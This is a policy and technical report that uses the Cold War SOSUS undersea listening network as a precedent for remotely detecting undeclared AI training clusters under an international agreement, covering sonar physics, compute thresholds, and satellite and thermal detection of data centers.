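# SOSUS as a precedent for passive, covert monitoring of large AI computing sites

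## What SOSUS was, and what monitoring AI computing would have to achieve

The Sound Surveillance System, or SOSUS, was a network of underwater microphones (hydrophones) that the United States Navy laid on the seabed from the 1950s onward to track Soviet submarines. Cables carried the signals to stations on shore, where operators watched for the low, steady tones of submarine machinery. The hydrophones only received sound, and until 1991 the Navy's official story was that the stations did oceanographic research. Because the system worked without Soviet cooperation, it is a possible precedent for how a state could find out whether a rival is running a large AI data center that an agreement forbids.

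### From the Hartwell study to 1991

In 1949 the U.S. Navy feared another war over shipping. Late in the Second World War, Germany had built submarines that could run their diesel engines under water by drawing air through a snorkel, and the Soviet Union was using German technology to build what became the largest submarine fleet in the world. According to the Navy's *Origins of SOSUS*, a committee of scientists wrote to the Navy in January 1950 to ask for a long-term program against the threat. A summer study of overseas transport, code-named Hartwell, followed. Its report that autumn identified real-time analysis of the low-frequency sound that submarines give off as the most promising way to detect them.

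There was already some evidence for this. Early in 1949 the Naval Research Laboratory detected submarines off California at 10 to 15 nautical miles. By the end of the year it had reached several hundred miles, because a layer of the deep ocean traps low-frequency sounds and carries them long distances. Bell Telephone Laboratories adapted a machine that made pictures of the frequencies in speech so that it could do the same for underwater sound. A full-size trial array followed in January 1952, off Eleuthera in the Bahamas. According to DOSITS's *The Cold War*, a short history from an educational project on ocean sound, it had 40 hydrophones in a line 1,000 feet long, at a depth of 1,440 feet. On 29 April a group of admirals watched the equipment track an American submarine, whose captain had orders to head away and make a box-shaped turn every 25 miles as a checkpoint. The admirals were convinced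 and left before the test ended. In June the Navy ordered six stations, and in September it raised the number to nine.

The first station, at Ramey Air Force Base in Puerto Rico, opened in September 1954. It began operating that November according to the Navy's history, or in February 1955 according to a log in *SOSUS/IUSS* by three veterans of the system, Castillo, Holdzkom and Smock. Either way, the Navy went from a study to a working station in about four years.

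SOSUS took longer to detect Soviet submarines. In 1964 and 1965 reviewers re-examined some 30 supposed contacts from 1955 to 1962 and accepted only one, a diesel submarine that the Cape Hatteras station had picked up in January 1962. That July the Barbados station detected a Soviet nuclear submarine on the other side of the Atlantic, as it crossed the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. In October, during the Cuban missile crisis, a patrol aircraft and a SOSUS station for the first time confirmed the same Soviet submarine. The Navy had therefore operated the network for about seven years with almost no confirmed contacts with Soviet submarines, and it is unclear from the log whether the arrays were missing submarines or few were there to detect.

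By the mid-1970s the network had grown to 20 shore stations and about 3,500 staff, according to DOSITS. In 1985 the Navy added ships towing long hydrophone arrays to the fixed arrays and renamed the combined system the Integrated Undersea Surveillance System. Staff numbers peaked at about 4,000 in the late 1980s. On 15 March 1991 the Navy dropped the oceanographic explanation and stated the real mission.

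### Computing as the thing to watch

Pacing the Frontier (2026), an open letter signed by employees of the leading AI companies, appeared on 28 July 2026. The signers include the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI. A copy saved the next day lists 1,171 names, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 on 2 August. The signers believe that their companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter names no particular tool, but an agreement to slow down would require each side to have some way of knowing that the other is slowing down too.

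Most proposals for checking such an agreement start from the hardware. Developers train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, on training clusters. A training cluster consists of thousands of specialised chips, usually in one data center, connected by a fast network so that they work as a single machine. Its size is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s require about 150 megawatts, of which the chips themselves use about 70. A cluster of 10,000 therefore draws on the order of 10 megawatts.

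The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives five reasons for verifying computing. Frontier training needs enormous amounts of it, and the amount has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. It takes up space and uses power, so outsiders can detect it. Governments can deny access to it, which is hard to do with data or algorithms that have already been copied. Inspectors can measure it. Finally, few companies have enough of it, and one firm, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also choose computing, by ruling out the alternatives. Electricity has many other uses, and stored data and algorithms occupy almost no space, so tracking any of these would mean inspecting much more of a country's activity.

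An agreement also has to set a limit on computing. Existing laws measure computing by the number of operations. New York's RAISE Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. FPF's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds the scope of California's law substantially similar, though CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists the size of covered models among the points on which frontier AI rules differ.

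A compute threshold of this kind suits a law that relies on companies to report. It suits a distant sensor badly, since nobody can count operations from outside a building. An outside monitor has to work with the relation

T = C / (n × r × u)

where T is the time a training run takes, C the number of operations, n the number of chips, r the rated speed of each and u the fraction of that speed the cluster sustains. An H100 has a rated speed of about 10^15 operations a second. If a cluster sustains 40 percent of that, a fair assumption for a large run, 10,000 chips need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, and 100,000 chips need 29. A developer can cross the threshold by building ten times larger or by running ten times longer, and only the first makes the site easier to find. Below some size a data center becomes hard to tell from any other industrial building, and a patient violator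 would aim for that size.

The threshold also changes over time, because better chips and more efficient algorithms let a forbidden capability fit into a smaller site each year. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the newest systems while others prepare defenses.

### Two tasks, and the one that resembles SOSUS

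Baker and colleagues start by having each party confidentially declare its large computing clusters, meaning thousands of high-end chips, and its large uses of them, meaning runs of several months. The verifier then has to establish that the declared uses are real and obey the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centers or in ones nobody has reported. For a comparison with SOSUS, it is useful to separate checking how declared sites are used from showing that no large undeclared site exists.

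For the first task, the verifier needs to know which models, data and code the chips ran. The proposed tools operate mostly at the site itself, and include security features in the chips, taps on the network and power meters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for instance, proposes a device for the link between a data center and the outside world, and leaves hidden computing out of scope. A distant sensor might show that a declared site is running and roughly how hard, but it could not show what the site is training.

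A SOSUS-like network would therefore serve the second task, the search for undeclared sites. This search matters as much as the inspections, because a state that intends to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. For this reason, Baker and colleagues treat a regime's overall chance of catching a violation as roughly equal to that of its weakest part.

The match is imperfect in one important way. The Navy knew that Soviet submarines existed and wanted to learn where they were. An AI verifier wants, in the ordinary case, to conclude that there is nothing to find, so silence from the sensors has to count as evidence. How much it counts depends on how good they are. Say the verifier thinks at the outset that a hidden site exists with probability q, and the network would detect such a site with probability d and never raises a false alarm. After a period of silence the probability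 of a hidden site is

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

If q is 20 percent, a network that catches half of all hidden sites lowers it only to 11 percent, while one that catches nine in ten lowers it to about 2 percent. Baker and colleagues mention 90 percent confidence as a level that a verifier might accept. The weaker network falls just short of that, at about 89 percent.

The calculation also requires the verifier to know d, and a lack of detections does little to establish it, as the years before 1962 suggest. The Navy could test the arrays on its own boats, and did so at Eleuthera. In 1961, according to Castillo and colleagues, SOSUS tracked the missile submarine USS George Washington from the western Atlantic to the United Kingdom. A state could similarly test its monitoring on its own data centers, but it would learn only about sites that resemble them, and a hidden site might be different.

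Policy analysts have begun to ask for such capabilities. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, answered the pacing letter with 23 recommendations. In the twelfth, it asks intelligence agencies to develop "unilateral means of AI compute monitoring". IFP wants them to learn where foreign competitors keep large quantities of computing and how they use it, through intercepted signals, human sources, satellite and infrared imagery, and accounting for chips along the supply chain. It gives two reasons. First, technical checks on declared sites only work if each side is highly confident that the other has no large unreported data centers. Second, the technology for inspecting declared sites is immature (by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on it), and governments may want a deal before it is ready. Intelligence agencies would then have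 to do much of the checking.

Baker and colleagues also include national intelligence among their six layers of verification, but with less enthusiasm. It has precedents, and a state may be able to do it alone. But it is more adversarial than the alternatives, third parties have trouble checking its results, and nobody knows how well it would work.

The think tank's list does not include a network of fixed sensors. Its precedents come from nuclear arms control and are the tracking of fissile material and Project Vela, a research program for verifying the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. Nobody appears to have published an argument that treats SOSUS as a precedent for monitoring AI data centers on land. Teague and colleagues discuss SOSUS only as an actual sensor, poorly placed to detect data centers sunk in shallow coastal water. This report therefore has to build the comparison from the literatures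 on undersea surveillance and AI verification, which have had little to do with each other.

### Passive, covert, fixed, unilateral

The four words describe separate properties, though all of them more or less fit SOSUS and are easy to confuse. An agreement on AI could call for some of these properties without the rest.

A passive sensor only receives what its target gives off. Hydrophones and ordinary satellite cameras are passive, while radar satellites are active because they send out microwave pulses and record the echoes. Some writers on AI use the word "passive" more loosely. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) classes energy monitoring as passive when it relies on power-grid data obtained by spies and as active when it uses devices to measure the grid, although a power meter is also passive in the strict sense.

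Monitoring is covert to the extent that the watched party doesn't know about it. A state can hide that a system exists, where it is, or how well it works. SOSUS was already partly known before 1991. Military Periscope's *SOSUS (Sound Surveillance System)*, an entry in a reference work on weapons, reports that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara publicly acknowledged the system in the late 1960s and that Soviet magazines first revealed where the arrays lay. A clearer example of covert monitoring is the sonobuoy, a small floating hydrophone. Teague and colleagues imagine a state slipping one into the water near a suspected undersea data center from a ship under civilian cover. Passive sensors are easier to hide because they emit nothing that would reveal them, but some are in plain view, such as a listening mast on a border hill.

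Fixed sensors can watch the same area continuously. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes an international network of about 300 stations that detects nuclear tests. Like SOSUS, the network is fixed and passive, but its existence is public and it is based on a treaty.

Unilateral monitoring does not need the consent of the party being monitored. In arms control, a state's own systems for this are called national technical means, and satellites are the standard example. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that satellite images revealed inconsistencies between companies' announcements and the activity on the ground. SOSUS was unilateral only toward the Soviet Union. It depended on friendly governments for access to some of the coastline it used, and the station at Shelburne, Nova Scotia, was a joint one with the Canadian navy from 1955.

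| System | Passive | Covert | Fixed | Unilateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOSUS | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| Camera satellite | yes | no | no | yes |
| Radar satellite | no | no | no | yes |
| Nuclear test-ban stations | yes | no | yes | no |
| Power meter in a declared data center | yes | no | yes | no |
| Sonobuoy under civilian cover | yes | yes | no | yes |

The sonobuoy comes closest to SOSUS, but the model that Teague and colleagues consider works for up to eight hours, while a training run lasts for weeks or months.

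## How SOSUS heard submarines across an ocean

A SOSUS array could listen for years, while a sonobuoy lasts for hours, but its range was even more remarkable. In July 1962, the Barbados station detected a Soviet submarine about 3,000 nautical miles (5,600 kilometers) away. The submarine was emitting a few steady tones, a layer of the deep ocean carried them down the length of the North Atlantic, and equipment on shore removed most of the noise that arrived with them. Rough estimates for each of these steps can separate what the Navy engineered from the natural conditions it was lucky to find.

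### Steady tones from machinery

A submarine's pumps and gearboxes turn at steady rates and emit sound at a few fixed frequencies, which acousticians call tonals. The propeller adds its own tonals at the rate its blades pass a given point and at multiples of that rate. A three-bladed propeller turning 270 times a minute produces tones at 13.5 Hz, 27 Hz, 40.5 Hz and so on. Water flowing along the hull also makes a broad hiss, but unlike the tonals, it is of little use at a distance because the sea makes much the same noise.

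Glenn Camp, an analyst on the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations, described such tones in 1946 and proposed looking for them with Bell Laboratories' speech analyzer. According to the U.S. Navy, his proposal was ignored. By 1950 a submarine group at New London was detecting diesel boats with filters an eighth of an octave wide. It found sound between 25 and 200 Hz, strongest at about 100 Hz, where such a filter passes a band nearly 9 Hz wide. Researchers at Woods Hole then concluded that the tones hardly drifted in frequency, so a much narrower filter would still catch them and admit less noise.

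A submarine's engines determined how often it emitted these tones. Diesel engines need air, so a fully submerged diesel submarine ran on batteries, and at low speed its electric motors made almost no sound that a distant array could detect. When the batteries ran down, the crew had to come up to periscope depth, raise the snorkel and start the diesels. On a long transit they would snorkel at about 8 knots. At that speed and shallow depth, the propeller cavitates, as bubbles form around the blades and collapse noisily.

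Bruce Rule, who analyzed submarine sounds for the Navy for decades, thinks the propeller mattered more than the engines. His *Faulty Intelligence Nearly "Sank" SOSUS During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) explains that the Soviet boats off Cuba saved fuel by snorkeling on one outboard propeller. The crew had to hold the rudder over to keep a straight course, which disturbed the water flowing into the propeller and made it louder. At long range, propeller cavitation was most or all of what SOSUS received from a snorkeling boat.

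A diesel submarine was also loud on the surface. The only valid contact from before the summer of 1962 began at nightfall off Cape Hatteras, with a boat heading home on the surface at 14 knots. When a diesel submarine submerged and ran on batteries, SOSUS lost track of it, and the Navy could only wait for the crew to recharge.

Nuclear submarines did not need to snorkel for air, so the radar and visual searches that had worked against diesel boats no longer worked. But a reactor needs its cooling pumps whenever it is supplying power. Howard (2011), a naval officer, adds in the history *Fixed Sonar Systems* that the designers of early nuclear submarines bolted machinery directly to the hull, which passed the vibration into the water, and kept noisy traditional propellers. These boats emitted tones the whole time they were at sea. Soviet designers eventually made them quieter, but in its first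 decades SOSUS could detect nuclear submarines more easily than diesel ones.

### The deep sound channel

Sound travels faster in warmer water and under higher pressure. Below the surface, the water gets colder with depth, which slows sound. Once the temperature levels off, the rising pressure speeds sound up again. Sound is therefore slowest at a depth in between, about 1,200 meters near Bermuda.

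The speed of sound in the ocean varies only slightly with depth. Near Bermuda, it stays between 1,480 and 1,560 meters a second from surface to seabed, according to a plot in Flicker's lecture slides, *History, Science and Technology of the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS)*. But these small differences bend sound toward water in which it travels more slowly. A wave that leaves the slowest layer, called the deep sound channel, at a shallow angle upward or downward curves back into it, overshoots and curves back again. It can continue like this for thousands of kilometers without touching the surface or the seabed, where it would lose energy with every bounce.

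Maurice Ewing and J. Lamar Worzel tested the idea in 1944 by setting off four-pound explosive charges deep in the ocean. A hydrophone picked up the blasts from up to 900 miles away.

A submarine is normally far above the middle of the channel. Much of its sound stays in the uppermost water and soon fades, but sound that heads down steeply enough enters the channel. Some of that sound returns to the surface in rings roughly 25 to 30 miles apart, so a ship can hear a distant submarine in one place and lose it a few miles further on. A hydrophone on a seafloor slope at the depth of the channel is much better placed to hear the submarine.

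Low frequencies travel farthest in the channel because seawater absorbs very little of their energy. Engineers measure such losses in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 3 dB is a factor of two in power, 10 dB a factor of ten and 20 dB a factor of a hundred. At 10,000 Hz, seawater absorbs about 1 dB per kilometer, so nothing detectable remains after 1,000 kilometers. At 100 Hz, absorption over the same distance is only a few decibels. Submarine machinery happened to produce tones in this low range.

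### Forty hydrophones and a strip of paper

A single hydrophone picks up noise from every direction. SOSUS engineers reduced this noise with beamforming, which combines the signals from a line of hydrophones to favor one direction at a time. In the 1,000-foot trial array at Eleuthera, the 40 hydrophones lay about 7.8 meters apart. Sound arriving from 30 degrees off the perpendicular reaches each hydrophone about 2.6 milliseconds after the one before. To listen in that direction, equipment on shore delays the signals to cancel these lags and adds them together. Only sound from that direction then adds up in step. With 40 hydrophones, the power of the signal grows 1,600 times, while the power of noise that is unrelated from one hydrophone to the next grows only 40 times, so the ratio between them improves by a factor of 40, or 16 dB.

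A different set of delays points the beam in another direction. Nobody has to turn the array, and because the hydrophones' signals all come ashore, the equipment can form beams in all directions at once. The width of a beam depends on the length of the array compared with the wavelength of the sound. Flicker uses the rule

beam width in degrees ≈ 60 × wavelength / length of array

At 100 Hz the wavelength in water is 15 meters, so a 305-meter (1,000-foot) array forms a beam 3 degrees wide. SOSUS beams were between 2 and 5 degrees wide, which for an array of that length corresponds to tones from about 150 Hz down to 60 Hz. Frederick Hunt, the Harvard acoustician who proposed using the deep sound channel to hear submarines, had asked for arrays at least 20 wavelengths long. A 305-meter array meets that minimum at 100 Hz, although Hunt had wanted the arrays to stand upright and the Navy laid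 them flat.

Each beam still contained noise from the direction in which it pointed. A LOFAR machine (short for "low-frequency analysis and recording") removed most of that noise. Bell Laboratories delivered the first in May 1951. The machine measured the sound in real time, in narrow bands each 1.5 Hz wide. A stylus swept across a strip of electrically sensitive paper, from low frequencies to high, and burned a darker mark where the sound was stronger. The paper then moved on a little and the stylus swept again. Random noise left a gray speckle, but a steady tone left a mark in the same place on every sweep, and over minutes the marks formed a line. When the submarine changed speed, the line bent.

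The operator therefore helped detect the signal by noticing a faint line that no single sweep would have revealed. This takes time, but Flicker points out that ships and submarines move slowly enough to allow it. A radar operator following an aircraft could not wait several minutes for a picture to form.

South (1998) divides later sonar processors at Johns Hopkins University into the same parts: a beamformer, a spectrum analyzer and a display. A processor can generally sort sound by direction and by frequency in separate steps without making signals harder to detect, so a rough calculation can add the gains from the two steps.

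### The sonar equation, worked at 1,000 kilometers

Flicker organizes the whole subject around the passive sonar equation:

SE = SL − TL + AG − AN − RD

All the terms are in decibels.

- SL, the source level, is the strength of the tone one meter from the submarine.
- TL, the transmission loss, is how much the tone weakens on the way to the array.
- AG, the array gain, is the improvement from combining the hydrophones.
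- AN, the ambient noise, is the background at the array within the band that the equipment analyzes.
- RD, the recognition differential, is how far the tone must exceed the remaining noise before an operator recognizes it. It is negative if a trained eye can find a line weaker than the noise.
- SE, the signal excess, is the margin left over. Above zero the operator will probably detect the submarine, and below zero probably not.

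The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't describe a particular submarine. The submarine is 1,000 kilometers from the array and emits a tone with a source level of 161 dB on the usual underwater scale, or about a tenth of a watt of acoustic power. The noise is 75 dB in each 1 Hz of bandwidth, which is plausible for an ocean with moderate shipping, and RD is zero.

Without a sound channel, the tone would spread out over an ever larger sphere. The area of a sphere grows with the square of its radius, so the loss at a distance of r meters is 20 log₁₀ r, which at 1,000 kilometers is 120 dB. With a channel, the sound spreads in all directions only until it fills the channel, say for the first 5 kilometers. Beyond that it can spread only sideways, like a ripple on a pond, and the loss grows half as fast:

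TL = 20 log₁₀ 5,000 + 10 log₁₀ (1,000,000 / 5,000) = 74 + 23 = 97 dB

Narrowing the analysis band reduces the noise in proportion. A band 100 Hz wide lets in 95 dB of noise, and one 1.5 Hz wide lets in 77 dB. The tone fits inside the narrow band, so it keeps its full strength and the signal-to-noise ratio improves by 18 dB.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | Tone on arrival, SL − TL | Noise in the band, AN | Array gain, AG | Margin, SE |
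|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hydrophone, no channel, 100 Hz band | 41 | 95 | 0 | −54 |
| With the deep sound channel | 64 | 95 | 0 | −31 |
| With 40 hydrophones as well | 64 | 95 | 16 | −15 |
| With the band narrowed to 1.5 Hz | 64 | 77 | 16 | +3 |

The tone goes from about 250,000 times weaker than the noise in the top row to twice as strong in the bottom row. Of that 57 dB difference, 23 dB comes from the ocean and 34 dB from engineering. Removing any one of the three improvements would make the submarine undetectable again.

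Some of these assumptions are generous. Forty hydrophones gain the full 16 dB only if the noise at each is unrelated to the noise at its neighbors, which is roughly true when they are half a wavelength apart, as they were at 100 Hz. At 50 Hz the gain would be closer to 13 dB. The sound channel is also imperfect. Sound loses 6 dB with every doubling of distance if it spreads over a sphere and 3 dB if it spreads only sideways. *SOSUS Versus the German Type XXI SS* (Rule, 2013) reports a loss of 4.1 dB per doubling for the submarine that Barbados detected in 1962. If that rate applied from 5 kilometers onward, the loss at 1,000 kilometers would be about 105 dB instead of 97, and the margin in the example would become negative. To restore the margin, the submarine would have to emit about 0.7 watts, or the operator would have to find a line somewhat weaker than the noise.

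### From bearings to a position

A beam gave a submarine's direction but not its distance. To locate the submarine, the Navy needed two widely separated arrays to detect it at the same time. Each array gave a bearing, and the submarine was near the point where the two lines crossed.

Crossed beams could place a submarine only within a large area. A beam 3 degrees wide is 52 kilometers across at a distance of 1,000 kilometers, so two such beams crossing at right angles overlap in an area of about 2,700 square kilometers. If they cross at 30 degrees, the area doubles. The position was also a little old, because sound takes about 11 minutes to travel 1,000 kilometers and about an hour to travel 3,000 nautical miles. A submarine at 24 knots covers 24 nautical miles in that hour.

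For these reasons SOSUS served mainly for cueing, in which a rough detection by one sensor directs a more precise sensor to the right area. In Howard's account, the shore stations passed their contacts to an evaluation center, which combined them with other information, such as bearings on the submarines' radio transmissions, and drew a "submarine probability area" on the chart. Aircraft or ships then went there and searched with their own sensors, including sonobuoys. This took time, and the search for a diesel submarine could fail if the crew finished charging the batteries before an aircraft arrived, whereas a nuclear submarine would still be making noise.

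### The record from 1949 to 1962

Most of the early successes were detections of the Navy's own submarines. The 1949 tests off California, which detected submarines at ranges of several hundred miles, used hydrophones at Point Sur from an earlier project called SOFAR. SOFAR was meant to find airmen who had come down at sea. They would drop a small explosive charge, and shore stations would work out their position from the times at which the sound arrived. The hydrophones were already in the deep sound channel, so the Navy could test how useful the channel was for detecting submarines before building anything new.

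The demonstration at Eleuthera in April 1952 was good evidence that the physics worked, but because the American submarine was maneuvering on instruction, it gave little evidence that the Navy could find a submarine whose position and habits it did not already know. The admirals also missed the long outward run that would have tested the range. According to the log kept by Castillo and colleagues, the Navy first evaluated LOFAR in June, the same month it first ordered stations.

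Tracking USS *George Washington* to the United Kingdom in 1961 was a harder test. According to Howard, stations on the American East Coast followed her. SOSUS had none in Europe or Iceland then, so by the end of the crossing she must have been at least 1,500 nautical miles from the nearest one. Again the Navy knew when she sailed and where she was going, and the Naval Submarine League calls the episode a demonstration. It still showed that SOSUS could follow a nuclear submarine for days. The Navy also learned that its own missile submarines were loud.

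Nobody had arranged the Barbados contact of 6 July 1962. The station reported a Soviet nuclear submarine on a bearing of 027 degrees, slightly east of north-northeast, and held the contact for several hours as it moved at 21 to 24 knots. A line on that bearing passes between Iceland and the Faroe Islands after about 3,200 nautical miles. According to Rule, the evaluation center in Norfolk accepted the report and forwarded it to the unit in New York that made the final judgment on such contacts. The unit decided that Barbados had instead picked up the twin turbines of a U.S. Navy oiler.

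Nothing more came of the detection until 1964, when someone at the Office of Naval Intelligence came across a patrol report from HMS *Oberon*. It described a Soviet nuclear submarine moving at 24 knots near 60 degrees north on the same day, a few hours after Barbados lost contact. The distance of about 3,000 nautical miles comes from matching a single bearing with the British report, since one array could not have measured it. The match in date, direction and speed is hard to attribute to chance. The operator had recognized the submarine correctly, but the organization did not believe it for two years.

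A trial in Norway the following year gives a better idea of routine performance against diesel boats. A Norwegian submarine of German wartime design snorkeled at increasing distances from a new array on the island of Andøya, out to 320 nautical miles. Rule, who directed the data collection, reports that the station detected every snorkeling period, and that even at the greatest distance the signal was an estimated 5 dB or more above the noise. Extrapolating from this, he calculates that the early American arrays, which had more gain, could have detected the same boat at over 1,000 nautical miles in the noisier Atlantic. The measured result is strong, although the target was again friendly.

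### Three physical conditions

SOSUS depended on tones that submarines made as a by-product of operating. A reactor needs its pumps, and a diesel submarine eventually has to charge its batteries. Crews could reduce the tones by slowing down, and designers could reduce them over the years (the Hartwell study already suggested cancelling them with sound in opposite phase), but neither could eliminate them and still have a working submarine. Sensitive equipment could pick up weak tones, but diesel submarines produced them only part of the time and could not be detected this way the rest of the time.

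SOSUS also depended on a medium that carried the signal far. The deep sound channel let a few dozen arrays cover an ocean. If the tones had faded within 15 miles, as they did in the first tests off Point Sur, the Navy would have needed thousands of arrays. The channel is a natural feature of the ocean, and the Soviet Union could not remove it.

The last condition was that the signal could be separated from the background. LOFAR is very good at separating steady tones from random noise, but many other things in the sea make steady tones, including the generators, engines and propellers of merchant ships. Whales puzzled operators for years. *The Cable* (2015), IUSSCAA's newsletter for veterans of the system, describes a fuzzy band at 20 Hz that operators called the "Jezmonster". It turned out to be the combined calls of many fin whales, each sounding about every 12 seconds. In October 1962,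 SOSUS was not finding Soviet submarines that other intelligence had confirmed were west of Bermuda. According to Rule, the unusual lines became evident only after the American blockade had reduced merchant traffic. Analysts then identified them largely because almost nothing else was left that could have produced them.

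## What a training cluster gives off, and from how far it can be detected

A training cluster gives off far more energy as heat than a submarine does as sound. The submarine in the worked example emitted a tone of about a tenth of a watt. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents turns about 10 megawatts of electricity into heat, a hundred million times as much, continuously throughout a training run. It also draws that power through cables, shakes the ground slightly and makes a lot of noise. How useful these signals are to a distant monitor depends on how far they travel and how many other buildings give off similar ones.

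### Waste heat and cooling equipment

The chips in a cluster must exchange data quickly, so operators pack them close together. One standard NVIDIA rack holds 72 chips and uses over 100 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. That is about ten times the power of a rack in an ordinary data center, and blowing air through the room can't remove the heat fast enough. Instead, liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips carries the heat to a water loop, and large machines outdoors release the heat into the atmosphere. Some sites use cooling towers, which evaporate water. Others use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes with rows of fans on top.

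A satellite camera can photograph this equipment from hundreds of kilometers up. An ordinary camera records reflected sunlight and not the heat itself, but the size of the equipment indicates how much heat the site can get rid of. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to turn a photograph into a power estimate. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate the capacity of each unit from a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. They then calculate

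IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to that of its computing equipment. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others.

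At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and used a model to estimate their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 MW. Most estimates are less exact. Based on product specifications, the true capacity could be as little as half the model's estimate or as much as twice it. Where Epoch has another value for comparison, the model's estimates are between 77 and 118 percent of that value, but Epoch tuned the model partly on the same data. Epoch expects four out of five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

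Analysts can also misread the equipment. Epoch at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and arrived at an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans, although Epoch expects this design to become less practical as racks grow denser.

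A verifier who wants to know whether a site is closer to 10 MW or 100 MW can tolerate an error of 40 percent. Finding the site is harder than estimating its power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a database that then covered 13 American sites, with about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, or about 15 percent. By 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Epoch mostly looks for the largest sites and doesn't try to find every site, so neither figure is a detection rate.

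Epoch finds sites by following leads from company announcements, news reports, other databases and its own earlier research. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, for example, analysts searched images of the county and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. FAS doubts that imagery is well suited to finding data centers without such a lead, since the buildings can be too generic. Epoch has therefore relied on public information to cue its searches and on satellite images for a precise look, but a state hiding a cluster would not announce even its general location.

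### Heat images of running equipment

Cooling equipment reveals a site's capacity but not whether anyone is using it. A thermal camera, which records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit, can help determine whether the site is in use.

The best-known case is xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, which ran partly on gas turbines parked next to the building. *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which opposed the turbines, records that an aerial survey found 35 of them on 9 April 2025. The mayor then said that only 15 were running, but thermal images taken for SELC on 24 April showed more than 30 in operation. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* gives the count as 33 out of 35. In January 2026, a thermal drone recorded turbines running at the company's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi,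 according to Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules*.

The Memphis survey is good evidence that a thermal camera can settle a dispute about whether a machine is on, but weaker evidence about data centers in general. Turbine exhaust is hundreds of degrees hot, while the air leaving a chiller is only somewhat warmer than its surroundings. The survey aircraft also flew over a site whose location was already known, and a government can keep foreign aircraft out of its airspace.

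A case from March 2026 is closer to what a verifier would need. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, a blog post by SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, describes a 50 MW data hall in Vineland. The reported start date was October 2025, and drone photographs showed the rooftop cooling equipment fully installed, but SynMax concluded from thermal evidence that the hall was not operating.

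Thermal cameras in orbit would avoid the airspace problem. The company SatVu launched HotSat-2, which has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, on 30 March 2026. FAS thinks that resolution would probably reveal useful signs of a working data center, but lists the idea as future research. Clouds block thermal cameras as well as ordinary ones.

Satellites can also measure the gases from on-site generators. SELC cites a study using NASA data that found 3 percent more nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived. In a city full of traffic, a change that small would not lead anyone to a site they didn't already suspect.

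### The size at which a data center looks ordinary

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a data center must be to evade each method of detection. They compare its cooling equipment at several sizes with that of other buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Typical cooling | Where else it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling-tower arrays or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings |
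| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

The largest of these three sites needs a building of only about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. An array of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to notice. A site with 1,000 chips barely looks unusual, and 100 chips fit into a 12-meter container.

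A program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images gives these estimates some empirical support. Koopmanschap and Barten report that in 2025 it recognized every data center in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Four sites are too few to fix the boundary, so the program might or might not recognize a site of 5 or 8 MW. The success rate also leaves out false alarms, which matter a great deal if a program has to classify every building in a country. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on this single analysis. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have capabilities that don't appear in open research.

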